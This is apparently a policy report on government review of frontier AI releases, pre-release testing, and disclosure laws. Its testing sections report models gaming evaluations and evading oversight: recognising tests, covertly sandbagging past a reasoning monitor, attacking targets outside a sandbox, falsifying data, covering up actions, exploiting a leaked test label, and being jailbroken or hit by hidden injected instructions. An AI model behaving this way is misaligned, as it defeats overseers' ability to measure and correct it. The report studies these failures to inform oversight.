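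Two cases show that a review can finish within two or three weeks, but they are poor evidence of how long one would normally take. Cabinet members were following both, both companies could spare experts to work with the government, and the concern each time was hacking, which testers can measure more quickly than help with biological weapons. Both cases also ended in release, so they don't show how long officials would hold a model they still thought dangerous.

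A routine system would also have to deal with queues. A CNN report carried by KEYT puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30. If each review took three weeks and CAISI could do only one properly at a time, it could complete about 17 a year, or about three for each of the five developers with testing agreements. That might be enough for major new models, but not for every update, and a developer whose model was third in the queue would wait nine weeks for its review to be finished.

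### The framework few people have read

The administration met its 1 August deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported two days later that the voluntary framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day. The official who confirmed this gave no details about its contents. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework.

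In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) explains that the White House showed the review framework to a selected group and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. A company that has read the rules can prepare its tests and schedule its launch around them, while one that hasn't may not learn that its model is covered until an official contacts it.

More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) quotes them as saying that the government has a "fundamental responsibility" to share how it reviews models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) adds that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which led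 the campaign with the Center for Democracy and Technology, had earlier compared AI with banking. It argued that a bank's outside auditors have to know what counts as a violation, and its customers have to know that someone holds the bank to a strong standard.

On 29 September, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for any AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes the accord as a voluntary safety pact and says Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing". The administration had not said how it would check compliance.

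The first dates came in December. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who will apply them. Neither deadline determines when a company may release a model, but an auditor with access to internal systems could learn about an unreleased one if the standards require the company to show it.

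### Who does the testing

CAISI is the part of the government best equipped to judge a new model, but it has no power over releases. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's language models. The article adds that neither federal officials nor companies are legally required to act on CAISI's findings.

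CAISI is also short of money and stable leadership. The Associated Press puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and in November the head of CAISI's parent institute was still filling in as director.

In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews while the government carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. CAISI had still not resumed publishing them in November, three months after the framework was finished, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Officials also disagreed about who should test models. CNN's sources said some wanted to send the work through the NSA,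 while others thought only CAISI had the right staff and the NSA's secrecy rules would hinder testing.

In the autumn the administration renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported on 12 October that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Both men's offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

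That explanation is believable, since at least four departments and offices took part in the June decisions. Some observers told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that the White House might alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry.

Officials could also press testers for a result that justifies blocking a company they dislike. Publishing the results would partly guard against pressure in either direction, because outsiders could compare them with the decision. Who employs the testers matters much more while the reports remain secret.

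### The case for state review, and the case against

Governments know things that developers don't. An intelligence agency may know which flaws in power grids or military networks remain unrepaired, and what foreign hackers can already do without the new model. Both affect how much harm a release would add, and the order's classified tests could take them into account. Officials can also help defenders use a delay well. The order sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches.

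The other main argument is that a rule for every company removes much of the competitive disadvantage of holding back a model. A company that holds back alone loses customers to rivals that don't, and in Gan's model of the AI race, the rivals slow down only partly in response. Even in its statement protesting the suspension, Anthropic supported giving the government legal power to block unsafe releases, provided that the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

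The events of 2026 offer only modest support for either argument. The warning about Fable 5 came from a private company. Kessler told Congress that the government makes its own assessments, but outsiders cannot tell whether classified knowledge changed the outcome. Officials did treat OpenAI's model as comparable to Anthropic's, which suggests some effort at consistency. But they used a binding order for one company and a request for the other, and Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order.

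Private, discretionary decisions also give officials leverage. Lutnick could change the list of approved customers at any time, so part of Anthropic's business depended on staying on good terms with him. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as openly disdainful of the company. There is no public evidence that his disdain influenced the June letter, and the similar limits on GPT-5.6 are evidence against it. But without published criteria, neither Anthropic nor the government could prove whether the motives were political. Foreign users have even less recourse, and European officials told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on Washington's decisions.

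The advantage to incumbents is probably narrow for now, because few small companies can build a model that reaches the hacking threshold. Developers that publish their models' weights have more reason to worry, because they cannot withdraw a model as Anthropic did in June. They need to know before release whether officials will object.

Much of the secrecy is also unnecessary for security. The test questions may have to stay classified, since they could reveal which systems are vulnerable or help a developer train a model to pass. The government could still publish who decides, how long a review may last, what a company must do to end a restriction and how it can appeal. Anthropic had to negotiate in June without knowing any of this. The rules of bank supervision are public, even though examiners keep their findings on individual banks confidential.

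## What testing before release finds and misses

Anthropic, the US government and paid outside testers had all tested Claude Fable 5's safeguards before Amazon's researchers got around them in June 2026. With more time, the testers might have found the flaw, or they might have just repeated attacks the model already resisted. The benefit of delaying a release therefore depends on which tests the developer runs in the meantime.

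### Six kinds of test

| Kind of test | What it measures | Documented time | Can it start on an earlier checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated capability tests | Scores on a fixed set of tasks | Days | Yes, and developers can repeat them during training |
| Expert red-teaming | What skilled people can get the model to do | Days to several weeks | Yes |
| Trials with human participants | How much the model improves people's work | 16 hours per person over three days, plus recruitment and grading | Yes |
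| Alignment audits | Whether the model misbehaves without a user asking it to | From one day | Partly, because later training can change behaviour |
| Safeguard tests | How hard it is to get round refusals and filters | From six hours to over 1,000 hours of attackers' work | Partly, because the final safeguards need their own test |
| Monitored pilot use | What the model does in real work | Weeks | Yes, staff often start with an early version |

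Automated tests are the quickest because software runs them and usually scores the answers. Tests that depend on people are slower. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic therefore ran its biological red-teaming and human trials on an earlier helpful-only checkpoint. It then compared scores on automated tests and concluded that the final model's dangerous abilities were similar to the checkpoint's. This saves time but works only if the automated tests can still detect differences between versions.

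More than a dozen specialists red-teamed the model to see how much it could help someone develop a catastrophic weapon, and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for insights that few experts in the world could offer.

In one of the trials, biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons experience tried to write a full protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and the 10 who used Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic would have treated an average below 1.8 as evidence of a notable capability.

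The groups were small, and an earlier group using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, better than the group using its successor. Differences between participants or trial conditions may therefore matter as much as a new generation of model. The participants were not novices, so the trial is only indirect evidence of how much the model would help a beginner.

Alignment audits often use invented situations, but developers can also replay real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past sessions and had GPT-6 Astra produce the next step of each, while another AI imitated the computer system's responses. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also showed a model pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked it to pick the real one. The model wrongly chose the simulation 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

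Most of these tests can run in parallel. Safeguard tests are the hardest to finish early, because each fix changes what the testers need to test.

### How long outside testers get

A developer's own staff can start testing during training, but outsiders can test only during an access window, the time they can use the model before its release. In the table, the figures up to GPT-5.5 come from miclchen's compilation of system cards and testers' reports. The last two come from OpenAI and from eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Apollo Research tests models for deception and sabotage, and SecureBio is a nonprofit that studies biological risks. The numbers of working days are approximate.

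| Model and launch | Tester | Time for testing | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AI Security Institute and Apollo | Less than a week | 5 at most |
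| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days | 3 at most |
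| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | AI Security Institute | No access before release | 0 |

Under the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, an evaluation standard from the same year, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. None of the testing periods in the table is that long. GPT-5's comes closest. METR received the model's first checkpoint 20 working days before launch, but METR's evaluation took only three weeks.

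A short window for outside testers doesn't necessarily breach the Code, since the developer's own evaluators may have had more time. The table includes only testers whose access time is public. Still, outside testing windows do not seem to have grown as models became more capable. Google gave outside groups Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" in early 2024, and the two most recent windows in the table are among the shortest.

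Apollo received a first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February, though Apollo has indicated that it had less time than those dates suggest. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it would have had to develop more experiments first, which it expected to take significant time.

Apollo reported results on Astra after three days, but warned that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. The AI Security Institute also had limited time with Astra. It measured some abilities that could help the model evade monitoring, but could not complete its tests of whether monitors can follow the model through long tasks.

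It is unclear why the institute could test Mythos 5 before release but not Mythos 5.1. An earlier incident during UK testing caused no real-world harm, but it led Anthropic to pause some outside cybersecurity tests and tighten containment. Other outsiders did test Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports that METR's findings were consistent with its own view that Fable 5.1, which has the same weights, was still much less capable than the company's human researchers.

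### What more effort buys

Ideally, an experiment would give equally skilled teams different amounts of time with the same model. The available evidence is less direct, but it shows that a low score may reflect the testers' tools or patience more than the model's ability.

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that does calculations on a chip. Opus 4.6 made the program 190 times faster with the standard scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic equates a 200-fold improvement with about eight hours of human work, so Opus 4.6 passed that mark only with the experimental scaffold.

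The standard scaffold also made Opus 4.6 look weaker than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, which had reached 252. Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, reached only 399 with that scaffold. On this task, better tools made more difference than a new generation of model. Users may find such tools after release, when the developer has already finished its assessment.

Tests can also miss a capability by ending too soon. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a well-protected browser using up to 64 copies of itself as assistants, while experts supervised without giving hints. It first succeeded after 29 hours, so a 24-hour test would have recorded a failure. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the browser's usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release.

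An outside security company, Irregular, also tested Astra. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. If OpenAI had relied on these results alone, it might not have rated Astra as Critical. Irregular's targets and methods differed from OpenAI's, so time alone may not explain the difference between their results.

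The number of attempts also affects the result. Gray Swan, which tests AI systems against attack, hid malicious instructions in material that Astra had to read. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% per scenario for Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models would have looked safer if tested with a single attempt, but a real attacker can usually try again.

Of the twelve company safety policies that METR reviewed, nine specify when or how often to test, but only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full capabilities.

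### How long safeguards hold

Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside red-teamers had confirmed that the final version blocked all the verified high-severity cybersecurity jailbreaks. The institute could not verify this. Testers cannot check a repair if their access ends when they report the flaw.

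Fable 5 withstood attacks for much longer. The outsiders Anthropic paid to attack it found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* quotes Anthropic as saying that outside red-teaming organisations then also failed to find one.

If attackers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate and need 330 hours on average, they have only about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. Finding none therefore makes an average well below 330 hours unlikely, but it fits easily with an average of 1,000. After a general release, 1,000 equally skilled people could do that much work in an hour. The paid outsiders were also looking for universal jailbreaks, while Amazon's technique worked on a narrower set of tasks.

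Automated attackers can find jailbreaks faster. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming of Astra used 200,000 A100-equivalent chip-hours, which 1,000 such chips could complete in a little over eight days. The attackers could see the model's private reasoning and the rules behind its safeguards. They found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI then worked to block. Four private red-teaming organisations could see which safeguard had stopped them, but they found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

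These results suggest that Astra's safeguards are stronger than GPT-5.5's were when British testers broke them. The hours of testing are not directly comparable, because the attackers had different skills, information and targets. For safeguards, the best use of extra time is probably a second round of attacks on the repaired safeguards by people who did not design them.

### Models that recognise tests

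A test of behaviour is useful only if the model would behave the same way in real use. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) highlight Anthropic's finding that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. The rate was higher in some of the most important scenarios, such as those testing whether the model would resist being shut down.

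Apollo measured how often Astra mentioned a test in its written reasoning. Astra did so in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, while GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% at the high setting. These figures can't be compared directly with the 29% for Mythos Preview, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

A model's recognition that it is being tested doesn't prove that it is behaving well only for the testers. When OpenAI replayed staff coding tasks, it found signs of such recognition in 9.6% of Astra's sessions, compared with 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. After OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Recognition the models stated therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated recognition still might.

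A model may also behave worse because it thinks a situation is unreal. The AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

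Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not know how much this affected its actions. The result would be less worrying if Astra attacked only targets it correctly judged to be fake, but models from other developers have wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before attacking them.

A model could also hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do this on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is evidence that Astra can sandbag covertly when instructed, but it doesn't show whether Astra does so unprompted.

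Repeating the same tests for another month would not solve any of these problems, because the model could recognise them just as easily. Testers need more realistic tests, such as replays of real work, or ways to suppress the internal activity linked to recognising a test. Anthropic suppressed such activity in its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. Both approaches take time to develop, but a developer can start on them before the model is finished.

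### Tests that have become too easy

A test stops measuring progress when every new model gets nearly full marks, a problem researchers call saturation. Anthropic used to give models a set of research tasks, reasoning that any model that failed them could not do much to speed up AI research. Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, exceeded top human performance on all of them. Anthropic acknowledges that the tasks no longer provide evidence that a model is below the company's danger threshold. It now relies more on trends across models and on reports from staff, which it calls inherently subjective.

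OpenAI has the same problem in cybersecurity. It has retired two tests that it used for its "High" rating, and Astra got full marks on one of their replacements, ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning setting tested. Some of that score may come from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI built another version of ExploitBench from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended.

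The way testers count refusals can also decide the result. On a biology test of practical knowledge that is rarely written down, Astra answered 63% of questions correctly, below the expert level of 80%, but it refused many of the others. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to avoid underestimating the model, which raised the score to 90%. OpenAI believes this test could be saturated too and is considering retiring it.

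Faulty tests can also go unnoticed for some time. In another of OpenAI's biology tests, models had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some early checkpoints worked out that exactly one would, because a label in the testing software included "single_true". OpenAI found the mistake by reading transcripts, which takes longer than collecting scores.

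Good replacements for saturated tests take a long time to make. OpenAI was working on new biology tests before it began testing Astra. Three of them use unpublished laboratory data so that a model can't have memorised the answers, and OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help set the thresholds. A developer that starts this work only after finding that its old tests are saturated may spend the whole release interval building new ones.

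### Failures too rare for a test

If a test of n runs finds no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n, because a higher rate would produce a failure in at least 95% of such tests. Three hundred clean runs make a failure rate above 1% unlikely. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence takes three million clean runs.

Apollo's work on Astra illustrates why better-behaved models need larger tests. In a simulated research task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra in 17 of 10,000. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about a 16% chance of seeing the behaviour, and might have reported that Astra never falsified data.

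Clear cover-ups by Mythos Preview were rarer still, occurring in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. Even if test sessions were realistic, testers running 100,000 a day would need 30 days to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in a million sessions.

A failure that occurs once in a million sessions would still happen about ten times a day if customers ran 10 million sessions a day. Testers can look for rare failures more efficiently by concentrating on the conditions that provoke them, such as impossible tasks or passwords the model can access. But they need some idea of which conditions to choose, and their first clue often comes from an incident.

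### Limited release as the test

One response to these limits is to rely less on tests before release. Mythos Preview's worst behaviour emerged only in monitored use by staff. Verma and Tkeshelashvili therefore argue that developers should still test beforehand, but that control should rest mainly on releasing a model in stages, watching it in use, handling incidents and repeatedly renewing permission to use it. The Frontier Model Forum also allows detailed assessments to continue during a limited release if the developer has already added safeguards strong enough for the range of possible results.

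Real use shows how a model handles a wider range of tasks than tests cover, and how it behaves when it isn't being tested. It also gives testers ideas. For example, the AI Security Institute based its exercise for Astra on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. According to eWeek, a newer Anthropic assessment found severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of simulated runs with Mythos 5, which selected partners had been using since June, and in about 30% with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour, but such high rates would have been useful to know before anyone had access.

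Limited release is a poor test of how a model could be misused. Anthropic's partners agreed to use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity, and they had no reason to spend weeks trying to defeat its safeguards. A month without incidents among 50 trusted organisations is weak evidence about what criminals could do, so developers still need to hire people to try to break the safeguards.

A limited release also works only as well as its monitoring. Some requests to Astra through OpenAI's API carry nothing that links them, so the monitoring system can't reconstruct a whole session or pause it automatically. OpenAI warns that a harmful action may happen before the system intervenes. A failure in a laboratory can be harmless if the isolation holds, but one in a limited release can harm a customer or someone who never agreed to take part.

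Limited release is probably the best test for accidents in ordinary work, if the developer can watch the model closely and withdraw it. It should come after tests for frequent misbehaviour and easy jailbreaks, which are easier to find in a laboratory. Limited release does not help a developer that publishes a model's weights in one step.

### What a short window can rule out

In three days, Apollo completed at least 30,000 runs of its research task with Astra, including 20,000 in which the instructions explained the harm that false data would do. A tester who found no failures in that many runs could conclude that the failure rate for that task was unlikely to be above one in 10,000. Testing for 20 working days, or 28 calendar days if the computers also ran at weekends, would lower that limit to about one in 93,000. Lowering it to one in a million would take 300 days at the same pace, or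 three days with about 100 times the computing power.

A few days of testing can therefore rule out common misbehaviour in the situations tested and any large decline from the previous model. It can also rule out a dangerous ability if the model has good tools, doesn't refuse the tasks, and still scores far below a sound threshold. On one of the new protein tests, for example, Astra scored 0.40 against a provisional threshold of 0.60. A score just below a threshold is much less reassuring, given how much a better scaffold helped Opus 4.6.

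A week of expert attacks can expose weak safeguards, as six hours of them did for GPT-5.5, but it cannot show that strong safeguards will hold against the public. Testing, however long, cannot rule out behaviour that appears only when a model does not suspect it is being tested, unless the testers can prevent or detect that suspicion.

The main argument for 20 working days instead of three is that, although extra computers can repeat automated tests faster, people need time to read transcripts, design experiments around unexpected results and check fixes. The stopping rule implies that a longer wait is worthwhile only while testers still have useful things to try. Apollo had ideas for new experiments on Opus 4.6 but not enough time to develop them, so a longer wait would probably have been useful for that model.

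## Who must be told, and who finds out anyway

Apollo had three days with Astra because OpenAI invited it. Hardly anyone outside an AI company has a legal right to learn about a frontier model before its release. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act come closest to granting one. Kwon and Casper trace most of the gaps in these laws to an assumption borrowed from product regulation, that danger begins when a product reaches the market.

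### When a model counts as deployed

SB 53 became law in September 2025, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require a developer to publish a transparency report before deploying a model, and both define deployment as making the model available to a third party. A company that gives a new model only to its own staff therefore does not have to publish a report.

Both laws have separate rules for internal use. A large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. It must review those assessments when it decides whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company. It must also send the state a confidential summary every quarter, so officials can learn of dangers from a model the public doesn't know about.

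In the EU, who must be told depends on how one reads several definitions in the AI Act. The Act applies to an AI system once its provider puts it into service, which includes supplying it for the provider's own use. Under Recital 97, an explanatory note, a general-purpose model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into such a system. Staff normally use a model through software that connects it to the company's code and computers, so Kwon and Casper think the Act covers most internal models in serious use. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, such as a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study it. Kwon and Casper think this exemption does not cover a model that helps engineers build the next product.

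The EU's Code of Practice requires a detailed Model Report when a provider places a model on the market. If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, internal models should need a report too. But for models that stay internal, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a general description of company policy. The boundaries are untested, so a developer could choose the reading that suits it until a regulator objects.

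| Duty | Trigger | Who learns | When | Does internal use count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE, transparency report | Giving a third party access to a new model | The public | Before deployment | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE, risk summary | Assessment of risks from internal use | State officials, in confidence | Quarterly | Yes |
| SB 53, incident report | Critical safety incident | State officials | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes |
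| RAISE, incident report | Critical safety incident | State officials | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes |
| RAISE, registration | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York | Department of Financial Services | Beforehand, then every two years | Yes, but it identifies only the developer |
| EU Code, Model Report | Placing a model on the market | European regulators | On placing it there | Unclear |
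| EU Code, incident report | Serious incident at any stage | European regulators | After the incident | Yes |
| Anthropic's framework, version 3.0 | Anthropic determines that an internal model adds significant risk | The public | Within 30 days | Yes |

Only the last row lists a commitment to tell the public anything about a model that stays inside the company, and that commitment is voluntary. Compliance with the US executive order of June 2026 is also voluntary, and the order covers only models with advanced hacking ability.

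### Why regulators may still not know

Kwon and Casper compared the wording of these laws with that of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, and found three ways an internal model could escape oversight.

The first is that neither state law defines "extensive" internal use. The word could refer to how long staff have used a model, how many systems they have connected it to, or how much they rely on its work. Mythos Preview would probably have met any of these tests by April 2026, when Anthropic's staff were relying on it heavily. It is much less clear whether it would have met them in its first week.

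The second is that internal models change more often than companies have to report on them. In one of Kwon and Casper's examples, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, but if the company treats each change as minor, it has nothing new to disclose until the next quarterly summary. The EU Code handles this better because it links reassessment to events such as access to new tools, but the provider still decides whether a change has undermined its earlier safety case.

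Regulators cannot check what companies tell them. The state laws require summaries but not the test data behind them. The federal bill would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights, but only from a developer that officials already suspect has an unreleased model. The bill's ban on unapproved deployment would apply only once a model left the company. New York's register will at least identify which developers to ask, but not which models they have.

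Stix and colleagues had reached a more hopeful conclusion in April 2025. They reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed laws in the United States and the EU, and found that most definitions of "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release, and that some explicitly included internal use. This is compatible with the later paper, because a law can cover internal models without giving officials any way to find them. Now that two state laws name internal use, finding the models is the harder problem. Both papers analyse wording, so they can identify loopholes but not how often companies use them.

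Stix and colleagues also studied how other industries handle dangerous products before sale, mainly biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides. They propose that a developer write a system card before internal deployment and share it with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. In return, companies might get help with energy supplies and security. Kwon and Casper compare AI oversight with that of nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it arrives. An AI regulator in California reads a quarterly summary. If staff start using a model in early January, the regulator might not hear of it until April, and the company could have replaced it by then.

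### Did Anthropic owe the public a discussion of Mythos?

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 24 February 2026, the same day that staff began using Mythos Preview. Under the policy, if Anthropic determines between its regular Risk Reports that an internal model poses "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models", it must publish a discussion of the model within 30 days. This requirement applies, at a minimum, to models that do large-scale, fully autonomous research.

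Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, asks whether this was too late.

There is a good case that Mythos Preview met the condition. In that discussion, Anthropic rated the model's risk of harmful autonomous action higher than any previous model's and said staff used it extensively as an autonomous agent. Anthropic also acknowledged in the model's system card that the new abilities could "significantly affect our previous risk assessment". If the model met the condition on its first day of use, the 30 days ran out in late March.

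The opposite reading depends on the word "significant". Anthropic rated the risk as "very low", so the added risk may have been too small to count. It also concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automating research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. The 30 days start only when Anthropic *determines* that a model qualifies. By the post's count, Anthropic was on time if it made that determination on or after 9 March, or never made one.

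The post's author finds the 30-day question unclear and thinks a different breach is more likely. The framework also requires a discussion when Anthropic "publicly" deploys a significantly more capable model. Many Project Glasswing launch partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the April announcement, so the limited release began before its official date. Anthropic's system card appears to treat the April release, which was also restricted to selected organisations, as a public deployment. If so, it is hard to explain why the earlier release to companies such as Microsoft and Amazon did not count.

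One commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means that an ordinary person can use the model, which no ordinary person could in March or April. On this view, the system card's wording was probably an oversight, perhaps left over from a plan for general release. This reading would clear Anthropic of the breach, but it would also mean that the framework had rules for internal and public models but none for the kind of release in between that Anthropic chose.

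Some readers also noticed that Anthropic had published a Risk Report on 24 February in which Opus 4.6 was the most capable model. The timing looks odd, but it is poor evidence that Anthropic planned to leave Mythos out, because starting internal use a day later would have done so with less suspicion.

The 30-day dispute concerns at most about two weeks of delay. The drafting problem is more serious, because a deadline that starts with the company's own determination does little to constrain the company. On 2 April, in version 3.1, Anthropic changed the wording so that the comparison is with models covered by an earlier Risk Report, not public models. According to the post, the framework still did not define public deployment. Counting the 30 days from first internal use would remove most of the ambiguity, because Anthropic already records that date.

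### What METR saw and could not publish

Officials get summaries under these laws, but Anthropic has let one group of outsiders see much more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. The company therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team received company equipment and office space, but that Anthropic could still require some redactions.

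The largest result so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

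METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow progress down. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

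The unredacted evidence is mainly an analysis of benchmark scores. It gives an acceleration of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so a sceptical reader has to take METR's judgement partly on trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes the case stronger. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) METR itself cautions that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

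Despite the redactions, outsiders learned that Anthropic was less sure about how much AI was accelerating progress than its public risk report suggested. That report, in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true one exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The difference matters because Anthropic's framework has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one.

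METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This assessment became public on 5 November, 113 days after that date. METR might never have been able to raise the point without access to the private report.

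The arrangement also has weaknesses, which METR itself disclosed. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, but it acknowledged that it could lose access to companies if it criticised redactions.

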